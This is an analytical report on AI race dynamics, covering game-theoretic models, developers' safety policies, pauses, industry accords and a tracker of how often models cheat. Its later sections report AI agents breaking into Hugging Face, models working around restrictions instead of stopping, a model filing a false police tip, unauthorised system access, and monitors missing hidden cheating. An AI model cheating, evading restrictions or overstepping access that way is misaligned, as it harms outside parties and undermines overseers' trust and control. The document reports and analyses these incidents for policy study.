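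Replacing one of the developers with one who is always careful would reduce the chance of disaster only from 10 percent to 9.2 percent, because the hasty rival would usually win. In this example, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's claim about changing one person's behaviour is almost exactly right.

A penalty on haste above 33.6 makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. Between 17.6 and 33.6, each developer does best to copy the other, so both will take care only if they trust each other to. In that range, a reliable way for them to check on each other could do as much good as a larger penalty. The penalty has to apply to haste itself, whether or not a disaster happens. If officials catch only half of the hasty developers, it has to be twice as large.

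### More teams and more information

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early formal model of an AI race between any number of teams, *n*. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, and its system works with probability *s* or causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

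A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. With *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and with *e* = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and those victories are now less safe, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

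s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If the result is greater than 1, the teams take full precautions. The formula implies that more teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous. A high μ makes it safer, because when capability largely determines who wins, a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

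| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 0% | 60% |
| **Only their own** | 33% | 67% |
| **Everyone's** | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity would reduce the 60 percent in the top row to 20 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

Adding teams can reduce the danger. When each team knows only its own capability, only the weak ones take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first against more competitors. With μ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

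Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information makes the race worse. The reason is clearest when everyone can see who is ahead. A leader with a rival close behind has to cut precautions until the rival would gain nothing by undercutting it, so the smaller the lead, the fewer precautions it can take.

But this finding depends on the details of the model. In *Uncertainty, Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found that public knowledge of everyone's capability is usually safer than private knowledge of one's own, because some competitors learn that they are far behind and stop racing. The exception is a race in which a small lead almost guarantees victory. Recommending secrecy based on the 2013 model alone would be unwise, and Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder trust.

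### Whether competition alone makes developers less safe

Dafoe later extended the argument beyond safety, writing that intense competition can push people to sacrifice anything they value that doesn't help them win. A critic replied that competition often improves safety, because customers pay extra for safe cars and baby products. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option, only 2 percent of buyers took it, so in the critic's view manufacturers left them out because customers didn't want them. The critic argued that competition produces too little safety when an unsafe product harms outsiders, and that the safety of advanced AI would not be a big problem if it could kill only its developers and their customers.

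Dafoe answered that he meant the safety of the developer, and perhaps of the world, more than the safety of a customer choosing a product. He agreed that competitors will provide any safety that helps them win, but said they will neglect the rest. How much they neglect depends on how much extra effort improves the odds of winning. Extra effort matters a great deal when rivals are level, but little in a lottery or when one side is far ahead. A developer might also accept a greater danger to itself to keep up, even if nobody else were at risk.

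Dafoe is right that a race can reduce safety even when disasters don't harm outsiders, as the example of the two developers shows. Suppose a developer that causes a disaster loses 200 and nobody else is harmed. Each developer's expected payoff is then 47 if both take care and 35 if both hurry. If only one hurries, its expected payoff is 63 and its careful rival's is 9.4. Each developer still does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so both hurry and end up worse off than if both had taken care. The externality in this case is that each developer's effort to win reduces the other's chance of winning.

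The critic still has a point about policy, because if the danger fell only on the two developers, a government might reasonably let them risk their own money, especially if customers got a better product sooner. Their haste is a public problem because it endangers everyone else.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much two incentives matter in the race to build more capable AI. Each developer wants the prize for leading the market, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In Gan's model, three developers divide their computing power among serving customers, safety, and research that makes their AI more capable. The race runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

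When the developers race, they put half of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend development to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent. If speed no longer helped anyone win the prize, the chance would fall to 12 percent, even though each developer still ignored most of the danger to the others. If the prize remained but each developer counted the full danger of its own research, the chance would be 33 percent. Competition for the prize accounts for about 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over whether the competition or the disregard for others is removed first.

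These percentages illustrate how the forces interact and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the competition so that the developers would race at the assumed speed. When the starting chance of catastrophe is 25 percent, the prize explains only 44 percent of the gap. The more dependable result is that neither force alone makes the developers race so fast. Even a policy that made companies fully responsible for the danger they create would solve only part of the problem, because they would still compete for the prize.

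### When safety research slows a race or speeds it up

Technical safety work can reduce the temptation to hurry by making caution less burdensome, but it can also increase that temptation by making haste less dangerous.

The case for lowering the alignment tax is that better methods allow a weaker law to work and, at some point, make the law unnecessary. Suppose new methods let a careful developer work faster, so that it beats a hasty rival 25 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. A penalty above 16.5, about half of what it took before, is then enough to make care the better choice whatever the rival does. If the careful developer's chance of winning rises to 40 percent, no penalty is needed.

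Now suppose the research halves the danger of haste, from 10 percent to 5 percent, and changes nothing else. In an unregulated race, both developers still hurry, and the chance of disaster falls by half. But the gain from hurrying against a careful rival rises from 17.6 to 31.1. If a penalty of 20 had been in place, and the developers had trusted each other enough to take care, the penalty would now be too small. Both would hurry, and the chance of disaster would rise from 2 percent to 5 percent.

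*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found this effect, known as *risk compensation*, in a longer race between two states. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version gives a better chance of winning but a greater risk of a disaster that would hurt both states.

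In one of their examples, the states are only moderately hostile and one of them is ahead. If the most powerful version of the technology has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, the states can settle into never deploying it. Below about 17 percent, both always deploy it. An improvement from 21 percent to 16 percent would therefore make the technology safer but increase the overall risk, because both states would start deploying the most powerful version. Further improvements do reduce the overall risk, since both states are already using that version.

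Safety research is more likely to help when rivals are bitter enemies, because they already take the largest risks. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a modest safety improvement until it has become a large one, or work on a weaker version of the technology so that states will prefer it.

The danger also depends on the gap between the competitors. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a competitor that has fallen behind will usually hold back unless it catches up. But if it is capable and the two sides are highly adversarial, it may cut corners because it has no better way to win. In that situation, catching up reduces the danger, so a policy meant to preserve one side's lead could make the other side more reckless.

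In Gan's model, risk compensation is only partial. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and developers kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit. This makes safety research less effective, but still well worth doing.

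Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe a race in which safety research favours restraint. Two companies choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and they are safe as long as the more capable one stays at or below it. If the threshold rises faster, each company gives up less by staying within it, so restraint is easier to sustain. But if exceeding the threshold becomes less dangerous, racing becomes more attractive. The worked example shows the same two effects, which suggest that funders should favour research that lets careful developers keep up over research that only makes reckless development less dangerous.

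Slower competition also helps safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which one line marks how capable AI is and another marks how capable it can be while people can still make it safe. Racing raises the first line faster and leaves less time at each level of capability to raise the second. It also draws people and computing power away from safety work. A policy that slows a race can make technical progress on safety more likely, and some of that progress will make the next slowdown easier.

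### Races in which developers can respond

Real developers can watch one another and change their minds, unlike the two in the worked example. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for *pacing the frontier*, or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Fudenberg and Koh ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

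In their model, a catastrophe permanently ends both companies' profits. If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, the companies slow down, because even a company whose rival never stops racing would gain by pausing for a while. At levels of danger in between, either outcome can be stable. Both companies will keep to a safe pace if each expects the other to do so and to respond to cheating by racing, but they will race if they expect a race.

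The worked example shows the same pattern when the loss from a disaster changes. If each developer would lose less than about 444, both hurry. If each would lose between 444 and 4,400, either both take care or both hurry. Taking care is the better response to a hasty rival only if the loss is above 4,400. That threshold is so high because taking care while the other developer hurries reduces the chance of disaster by less than one percentage point. A developer that expects its rival to hurry therefore has little reason to hold back, even if it is very afraid of a disaster.

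*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents an extreme case of this logic. In its model, a shared catastrophe has no effect on the competitors' decisions because each would suffer it whoever moved first, and the fear of coming second determines when they move. The two models reach opposite results because they make different assumptions about what restraint achieves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading company that pauses makes the world safer for a while, and its rival may pause too. Persuading developers that AI is dangerous is therefore most useful when they also have some reason to think their own restraint will matter.

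To keep to a safe pace, companies need to know what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that can hide a new model until they release it. A longer delay lets a company that cheats build a bigger lead before anyone reacts, so at moderate levels of danger the companies can keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities adds danger, but the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to what they learn. When rivals can respond, openness about models that a company uses only internally can support an agreement. OpenAI was testing a model of this kind when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

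A leader might also persuade the side that is behind to give up a risky technology by sharing other discoveries in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) finds that this bargain can hold without an outside enforcer. When the rewards for winning are high, though, it works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small.

### Restraint by one company and rules for all

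Gan's model is less bleak than the worked example about what one company can do by itself. The common rule in that model nearly halts capability research, cutting it to 0.06 percent of computing power. If only one of the three developers adopts the rule, the other two reduce their capability research somewhat, from 50 percent of computing power to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it covered everyone. If the model is anywhere near right, a careful company does some good, but about three-quarters of the benefit depends on its rivals adopting the rule too.

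On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the main American agreement between the companies. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is not designed to slow the companies down.

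The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model each company still has as much to gain from racing. Its audits could still reduce the danger by getting companies to do more safety work. If every developer raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 percent to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though the race would speed up. Under a common speed rule, the same safety effort would reduce it to 4 percent. Gan's model doesn't cover how well the audits would work, and an honest auditor might stop a dangerous project that the model treats as inevitable.

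Companies could also cooperate on research without agreeing to slow down. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that frontier developers coordinate their safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. Sharing a method gives no company an advantage over the others, so companies give up less by sharing than by slowing down. Whether sharing makes the race safer depends, again, on whether the method mainly helps careful developers or mainly makes rushing less dangerous.

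Any agreement between competitors raises questions under antitrust law, which exists to stop rivals from colluding at their customers' expense. Gan notes that even the regular meetings on safety standards to which the accord commits its signatories may cause antitrust concerns. An agreement to limit speed would raise greater concerns, since customers would wait longer for better models. Critics of pacing also warn that government intervention could protect today's leading companies. A speed limit needs a lawful basis and a way for newcomers to enter, or it may become the kind of cartel Stigler described.

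An alternative in Gan's model is for every developer to publish all its discoveries about AI capabilities immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and they would all slow down to the pace of the common rule. But in practice developers publish late and leave things out, and publication would also give the research to foreign competitors and anyone else who wanted to misuse it. Because this remedy ends the race by spreading the technology, it helps only if the race is more dangerous than the spread.

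### What the models leave out

The worked example counts only the developers' own losses. Suppose a disaster would also cause losses of 10,000 for everyone else. Moving both developers from haste to care lowers the chance of disaster by eight percentage points, which reduces outsiders' expected loss by 800, far more than the 33.6 needed to change a developer's choice. But the example also ignores patients and customers who would benefit from getting better AI sooner, and it assumes that customers never reward care. Safety may help a developer win if its customers fear an unreliable system, as the critic of Dafoe's argument said.

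People may not play such games as the theory predicts. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with advanced language models in a simulated AI race that lasts nine rounds on average. Unsafe development earns more than safe development in every round, but it adds to the risk that the winner suffers a setback. People's strategies varied more than those of the language models, which tended towards extremes. Policymakers who assume that every executive will race whenever it is profitable could misjudge how much voluntary restraint there will be and how far they can rely on it.

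The example's most important assumption is that both developers know exactly how dangerous haste is. Without a rival, either would take care, because a developer certain to finish first would expect a payoff of 94 from care and only 70 from haste. Competition is therefore the only reason for haste in the example. But a real company might hurry even without a rival if it wrongly believed that its system was safe. In that case, slowing its competitors would not help much, but a convincing test of the system might.

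## What AI companies have done when safety and advantage conflicted

Since 2023 the leading AI developers have published promises about when they would slow down, and in the second half of 2026 two of them stopped some of their work. Their record is a rough test of whether competition drives developers to take risks. If it does, we would expect companies to weaken their most burdensome promises as rivals catch up, and any restraint they still show to be minor, brief or shared with competitors. If they take risks mostly because they misjudge the danger, we would expect them to change course when an incident reveals their mistake, whatever their rivals are doing.

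### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic (2023) made the clearest promise in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company sorted models into safety levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens, and set stricter safeguards for each level. It committed to pause training "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures", and to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" these protocols.

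In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy also allowed for "a substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe.

In a footnote to version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025), Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the risk. In that case it would publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. But it kept its pledge to stop training any model that needed stronger security until that security was ready.

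In February 2026 the company replaced that pledge. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the update as the policy's most significant yet. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever others do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry. In the July 2026 version, it wrote of the ambitious set that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

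In the July version, Anthropic still promises to delay development of "highly capable" models in two situations. These are models that could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or would roughly double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level has its risks under control and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse.

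Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, a situation where the race models predict some of the strongest pressure to cut corners. Anthropic will decide what to do in such a race case by case, though it says it "would strongly consider pausing".

The second promise resembles the strategy that can sustain a safe pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each company holds back as long as the others do. Unlike an unconditional promise, a conditional one can give rivals a reason to reciprocate. But it depends on knowing what rivals are doing, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply.

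### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement: its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act; the political climate had turned against regulation; and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

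Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

Competition is therefore part of Anthropic's own explanation, but the company was anticipating a problem. In July it wrote that the situation it feared, pausing while careless rivals carried on, "has not yet arisen". It had introduced its third level of safeguards in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could manage and gave up the pledge before honouring it put the company at a disadvantage, as we would expect if incentives strongly influence what companies do.

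A sincere belief that pausing alone would achieve nothing could have led to the same decision. In the worked example of a race, one careful developer barely reduces the chance of disaster, so the belief isn't unreasonable. But every developer can reason this way, and if they all do, nobody pauses.

A California law might also have given Anthropic a reason to promise less, though it is unlikely to be the original motive. Since January 2026, the month before Anthropic rewrote its policy, the state has been able to fine large developers that break their own safety frameworks. But the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite said in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that they had been pushing for it for about a year, so their push began well before California passed the law in September 2025.

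Regulation may have affected how companies arrange their documents. Anthropic puts its legal duties in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI did something similar in May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework for California and EU law. OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices beyond what the law required. Companies may separate the documents simply because that makes them easier to manage, but doing so could also make it harder for a regulator to enforce the more ambitious promises.

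### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The employee argues in Anthropic's defence that it could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. In the same post, the employee accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A critic replying to the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that Anthropic could have written a conditional policy from the start, and that it had "clearly" presented the original as unconditional.

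The documents support the defence for 2025 but not for 2023. The first policy could be amended with the board's approval, but its only exception for other developers' behaviour was an emergency in which global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition from a rival with weaker safeguards would not have qualified. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless. This loss of trust weakens the new policy as well as the company's reputation, because a conditional promise influences rivals only if they believe it.

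The old policy still did some good while it lasted. Anthropic says it led the company to build better classifiers for blocking help with biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, so companies were then copying one another's precautions.

The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must both approve the report. Anthropic can still use its rivals as an excuse, but if it decides to go ahead largely because their models are dangerous anyway, it must publicly explain how its safeguards compare with theirs.

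### What OpenAI and Google wrote about rivals

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. A new clause said OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI explained the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

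Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, which does give a reckless competitor some influence over OpenAI's standards. The conditions limit that influence, though OpenAI would judge whether it had met them. Anthropic's 2025 footnote did not require the company to keep stronger safeguards than the competitor, so OpenAI's text was stricter on this point.

Google DeepMind called its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, exploratory. In the February 2025 version, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. It reasoned that some precautions do society little good unless everyone takes them. For example, protecting one company's model from theft helps little if a thief can steal a similar model from another company.

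By the spring of 2025, all three companies had reserved some freedom to do less on safety if their rivals did less. This is good evidence that competition affects what companies are willing to promise, but weaker evidence about how they act, since they may not use that freedom.

Competition doesn't determine everything in AI companies' safety frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous abilities its framework tracks, saying it would handle the problem through its usage rules and other measures. Five months later its competitor Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, which is nearly the same risk, to its own list.

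### Did all three go back on their commitments?

ARI goes further and accuses all three companies of having "walked back or worked around" their safety promises since 2024. It gives no examples, but some are on the public record.

The claim is plainly true of Anthropic, which has dropped its pledge to pause. Some smaller changes had nothing to do with rivals. In May 2025, the month it first applied its third level of safeguards, Anthropic exempted itself from protecting its models against theft by sophisticated insiders. It justified this in the policy's changelog by saying that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from many users getting round its safeguards. That may be right, but the timing suggests that Anthropic may have adjusted the standard to what it could meet.

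Anthropic has also redefined the threshold for automated AI research twice since February 2026. Under the July wording, a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI has greatly accelerated research but other factors have slowed it by as much. Anthropic says the definition is meant to capture runaway acceleration and has been hard to pin down. The promises to delay development depend on this definition, and the company itself decides when a model has crossed the threshold.

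The evidence against OpenAI includes its removal of persuasion from its safety framework and a disputed release. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework required for models with its level of hacking ability. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. If the watchdog was right, OpenAI worked around a commitment in the sense ARI describes; otherwise, OpenAI had written a safety rule that careful readers could not interpret.

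The case against Google is the weakest, partly because Google had promised less. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a safety report about three weeks later. Sixty British legislators said this broke a pledge Google had made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google said it was keeping its commitments. ARI's sentence is defensible, but it makes the three records sound more alike than they are, because a late report is much less serious than an abandoned pause.

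### OpenAI's two pauses

Pressure on OpenAI grew quickly after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 4 August, White House officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss government reviews of models before launch. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) linked the meeting to a series of incidents in which models had seemingly gone rogue. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the meeting produced a voluntary framework.

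Two weeks later, on 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. The timing fits both the break-in and the threat of regulation, but the pause made more sense as a response to the break-in, since OpenAI had found that training reinforced its models' cheating. Officials were discussing checks before launch, and a pause in training would have done little to satisfy them.

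OpenAI paused work again on 20 September, suspending the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It did so because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November. OpenAI stopped more work than in August, over what seems to have been a smaller failure. In early July, by contrast, its leaders had failed to recognise the warning signs in a related security incident.

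Some of the changes have lasted. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company took precautions in September that had been available in June, and it still had competitors when it did so. Misjudgment must therefore explain part of its earlier behaviour.

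It is harder to say how far the pauses set OpenAI back. The second lasted eleven days and did not stop the company from selling any of its products. During that pause, on 29 September, OpenAI unveiled a range of products, including a new personal assistant, at its annual developer event. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI reported in mid-November that OpenAI's newest model roughly matched Anthropic's best on Epoch's capabilities index. OpenAI might have been ahead without the pauses, but it remained competitive. The episode is therefore little evidence of what the company would do if safety required it to fall a year behind.

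Sam Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay could be a real sacrifice, because public investors would have brought in money. They would also have demanded growth. But Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors then, which made waiting easier.

### Anthropic's suspension of internet access

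On 9 October Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

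In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The suspension again followed incidents. Mascellino reported at the end of September that Anthropic had already disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The new cases involved the police and federal agencies, whose complaints carry more weight than those of a private website. No regulator ordered the suspension, so conscience may have played a part, but by then Anthropic also had good reason to fear how officials would respond to another incident.

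The suspension makes tests less realistic and perhaps slower, since the agents customers use need the internet. But Anthropic didn't have to withdraw a product, and OpenAI, a leading rival, accepted a similar restriction on its training within weeks, so neither company loses much ground to the other. Customers may also have influenced both companies, because a business that buys an AI agent doesn't want it breaking into other people's computers, but the evidence for this is only circumstantial.

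### Restricted releases

Restricting the release of a finished model is a better test of a company's priorities, because the company gives up sales. But the US government prompted the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so neither case shows what the companies would have done on their own.

Anthropic's earlier decision to restrict Mythos is different. In April the company announced that the model had exceptional hacking abilities, and it offered a preview only to selected organisations so that they could fix their software first. No catastrophe had occurred, and no law required the restriction. Of all these cases, conscience best explains this one, although a company can also benefit commercially from selling an expensive new model to a few large customers while publicising it to everyone else.

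The Center for American Progress traces the June executive order to this announcement. Within weeks of the order, the government used export controls to take Anthropic's models off the market. Anthropic's warning was not the only cause, but other developers could reasonably conclude that being frank about a dangerous model would get them into trouble. A government that wants companies to report dangers early has to make sure that the first company to do so isn't worse off than those that keep quiet.

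In most of these cases, companies acted after something had gone wrong. Competition did not prevent them from responding, but it may help explain why they hadn't acted sooner. OpenAI's executives suggested as much when they told worried employees that testing had to stay on schedule. Learning from incidents can work for small failures, but it works for catastrophic risk only if small failures come first and people recognise them.

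### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, on 29 September. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) uses the second name and describes the document as a path towards self-regulation.

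The one-page text, as Mascellino describes it, sets out four layers of control. First, a company that trains or deploys frontier models should monitor their capabilities and alignment, and make sure the models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them and see that the company acts on those reports.

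The second layer might have caught OpenAI's failure to switch on its monitors in July. But the four layers don't define how much risk is too much or require a company to stop when an auditor finds a serious fault.

There is also no penalty for ignoring them. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said of the companies, "They're really going to be policing each other". Rivals have a motive to expose one another's failures, but they need information to do so. The auditors report to the company's own board, and the only contact the accord arranges between competitors is a series of meetings about standards. In the race models, companies can enforce restraint on one another when each can see what the others are doing, and the four layers don't provide that visibility.

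The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Amodei called it only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself, and said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu describes it as the government's answer to the recent safety failures, which suggests why companies that wanted regulation and companies that didn't could all sign, since the accord could serve as a first step towards regulation or as an alternative to it. Signing required little of them, so it is weak evidence of how they would behave when safety conflicts with their own advantage.

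In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others signed a further set of pledges, the Dumfries House Principles, which contain ten commitments to a "human-centred approach" to AI. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the principles grew out of a meeting King Charles III had called in Scotland two months earlier.

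### How often different companies' models cheat

In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which adds evidence about AI companies' models to the evidence that promises and pauses provide about the companies themselves. The tracker shows how often AI agents cheated across 25 test scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
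| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** | Google | 8.0% |
| **Grok 4.7** | xAI | 50.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | Google | 62.8% |

Grok 4.7 cheated about 64 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone who thinks the organisation matters most could attribute this to different priorities. The difference also fits the prediction that developers that fall behind will cut corners, since Musk conceded in November that even xAI's next model was not as good as one of Anthropic's. But xAI is a single case, and Google's results complicate both explanations. The cheating rates of Google's two models differ by 55 percentage points, slightly more than the gap between OpenAI's and xAI's models.

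A regulator that judged Google by Gemini 4 Neon would badly misjudge Gemini 3.8 Flash. A developer's reputation is therefore no substitute for testing each model, which supports rules about systems. The company still matters, because Google chose to release the model whatever the reason for its behavior. Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line, and this one belongs to an earlier generation. Google may have chosen to spend less on training it to behave, or may not yet have known how to prevent cheating. The two scores can't show which explanation is correct.

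The differences between companies are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's model had the lowest rate five months after OpenAI's agents caused the best-known cheating incident of the year. The company began rewarding models for stopping when a task is impossible, and this new training may explain the low rate. Checking that would require running the same scenarios on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the break-in. More generally, testers would need several models from each developer, including cheap and expensive ones from the same period, to separate the influence of companies from that of models.

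A low score may also mean that a model hides its cheating well. The UK AI Security Institute uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its tests, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. If Gray Swan's method has the same weakness, its scores will understate cheating most for the models that hide it best.

Even if the 0.8 percent rate is accurate, it isn't negligible for a company that runs many agents. It would mean about 80 cheating runs in every 10,000, and OpenAI's July tests involved tens of thousands of agents that could pass discoveries to one another. The harm from those runs depends on whether the agents can reach the internet, can communicate and are being watched. The company decides these things, and a test of the model alone doesn't measure them.

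## Liability, insurance and inspection

Companies decide whether their AI agents can reach the internet and whether anyone monitors them. Governments can influence these decisions by making companies pay for the harm they cause, requiring them to carry insurance, or sending in inspectors. The effect of these measures depends on how much a company stands to lose and how much outsiders can find out.

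### When a company can't pay for the harm

A company is *judgment-proof* if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a company treats any liability larger than its assets as equal to its assets. It therefore takes too little care and may start dangerous projects that it would avoid if it had to bear the full loss.

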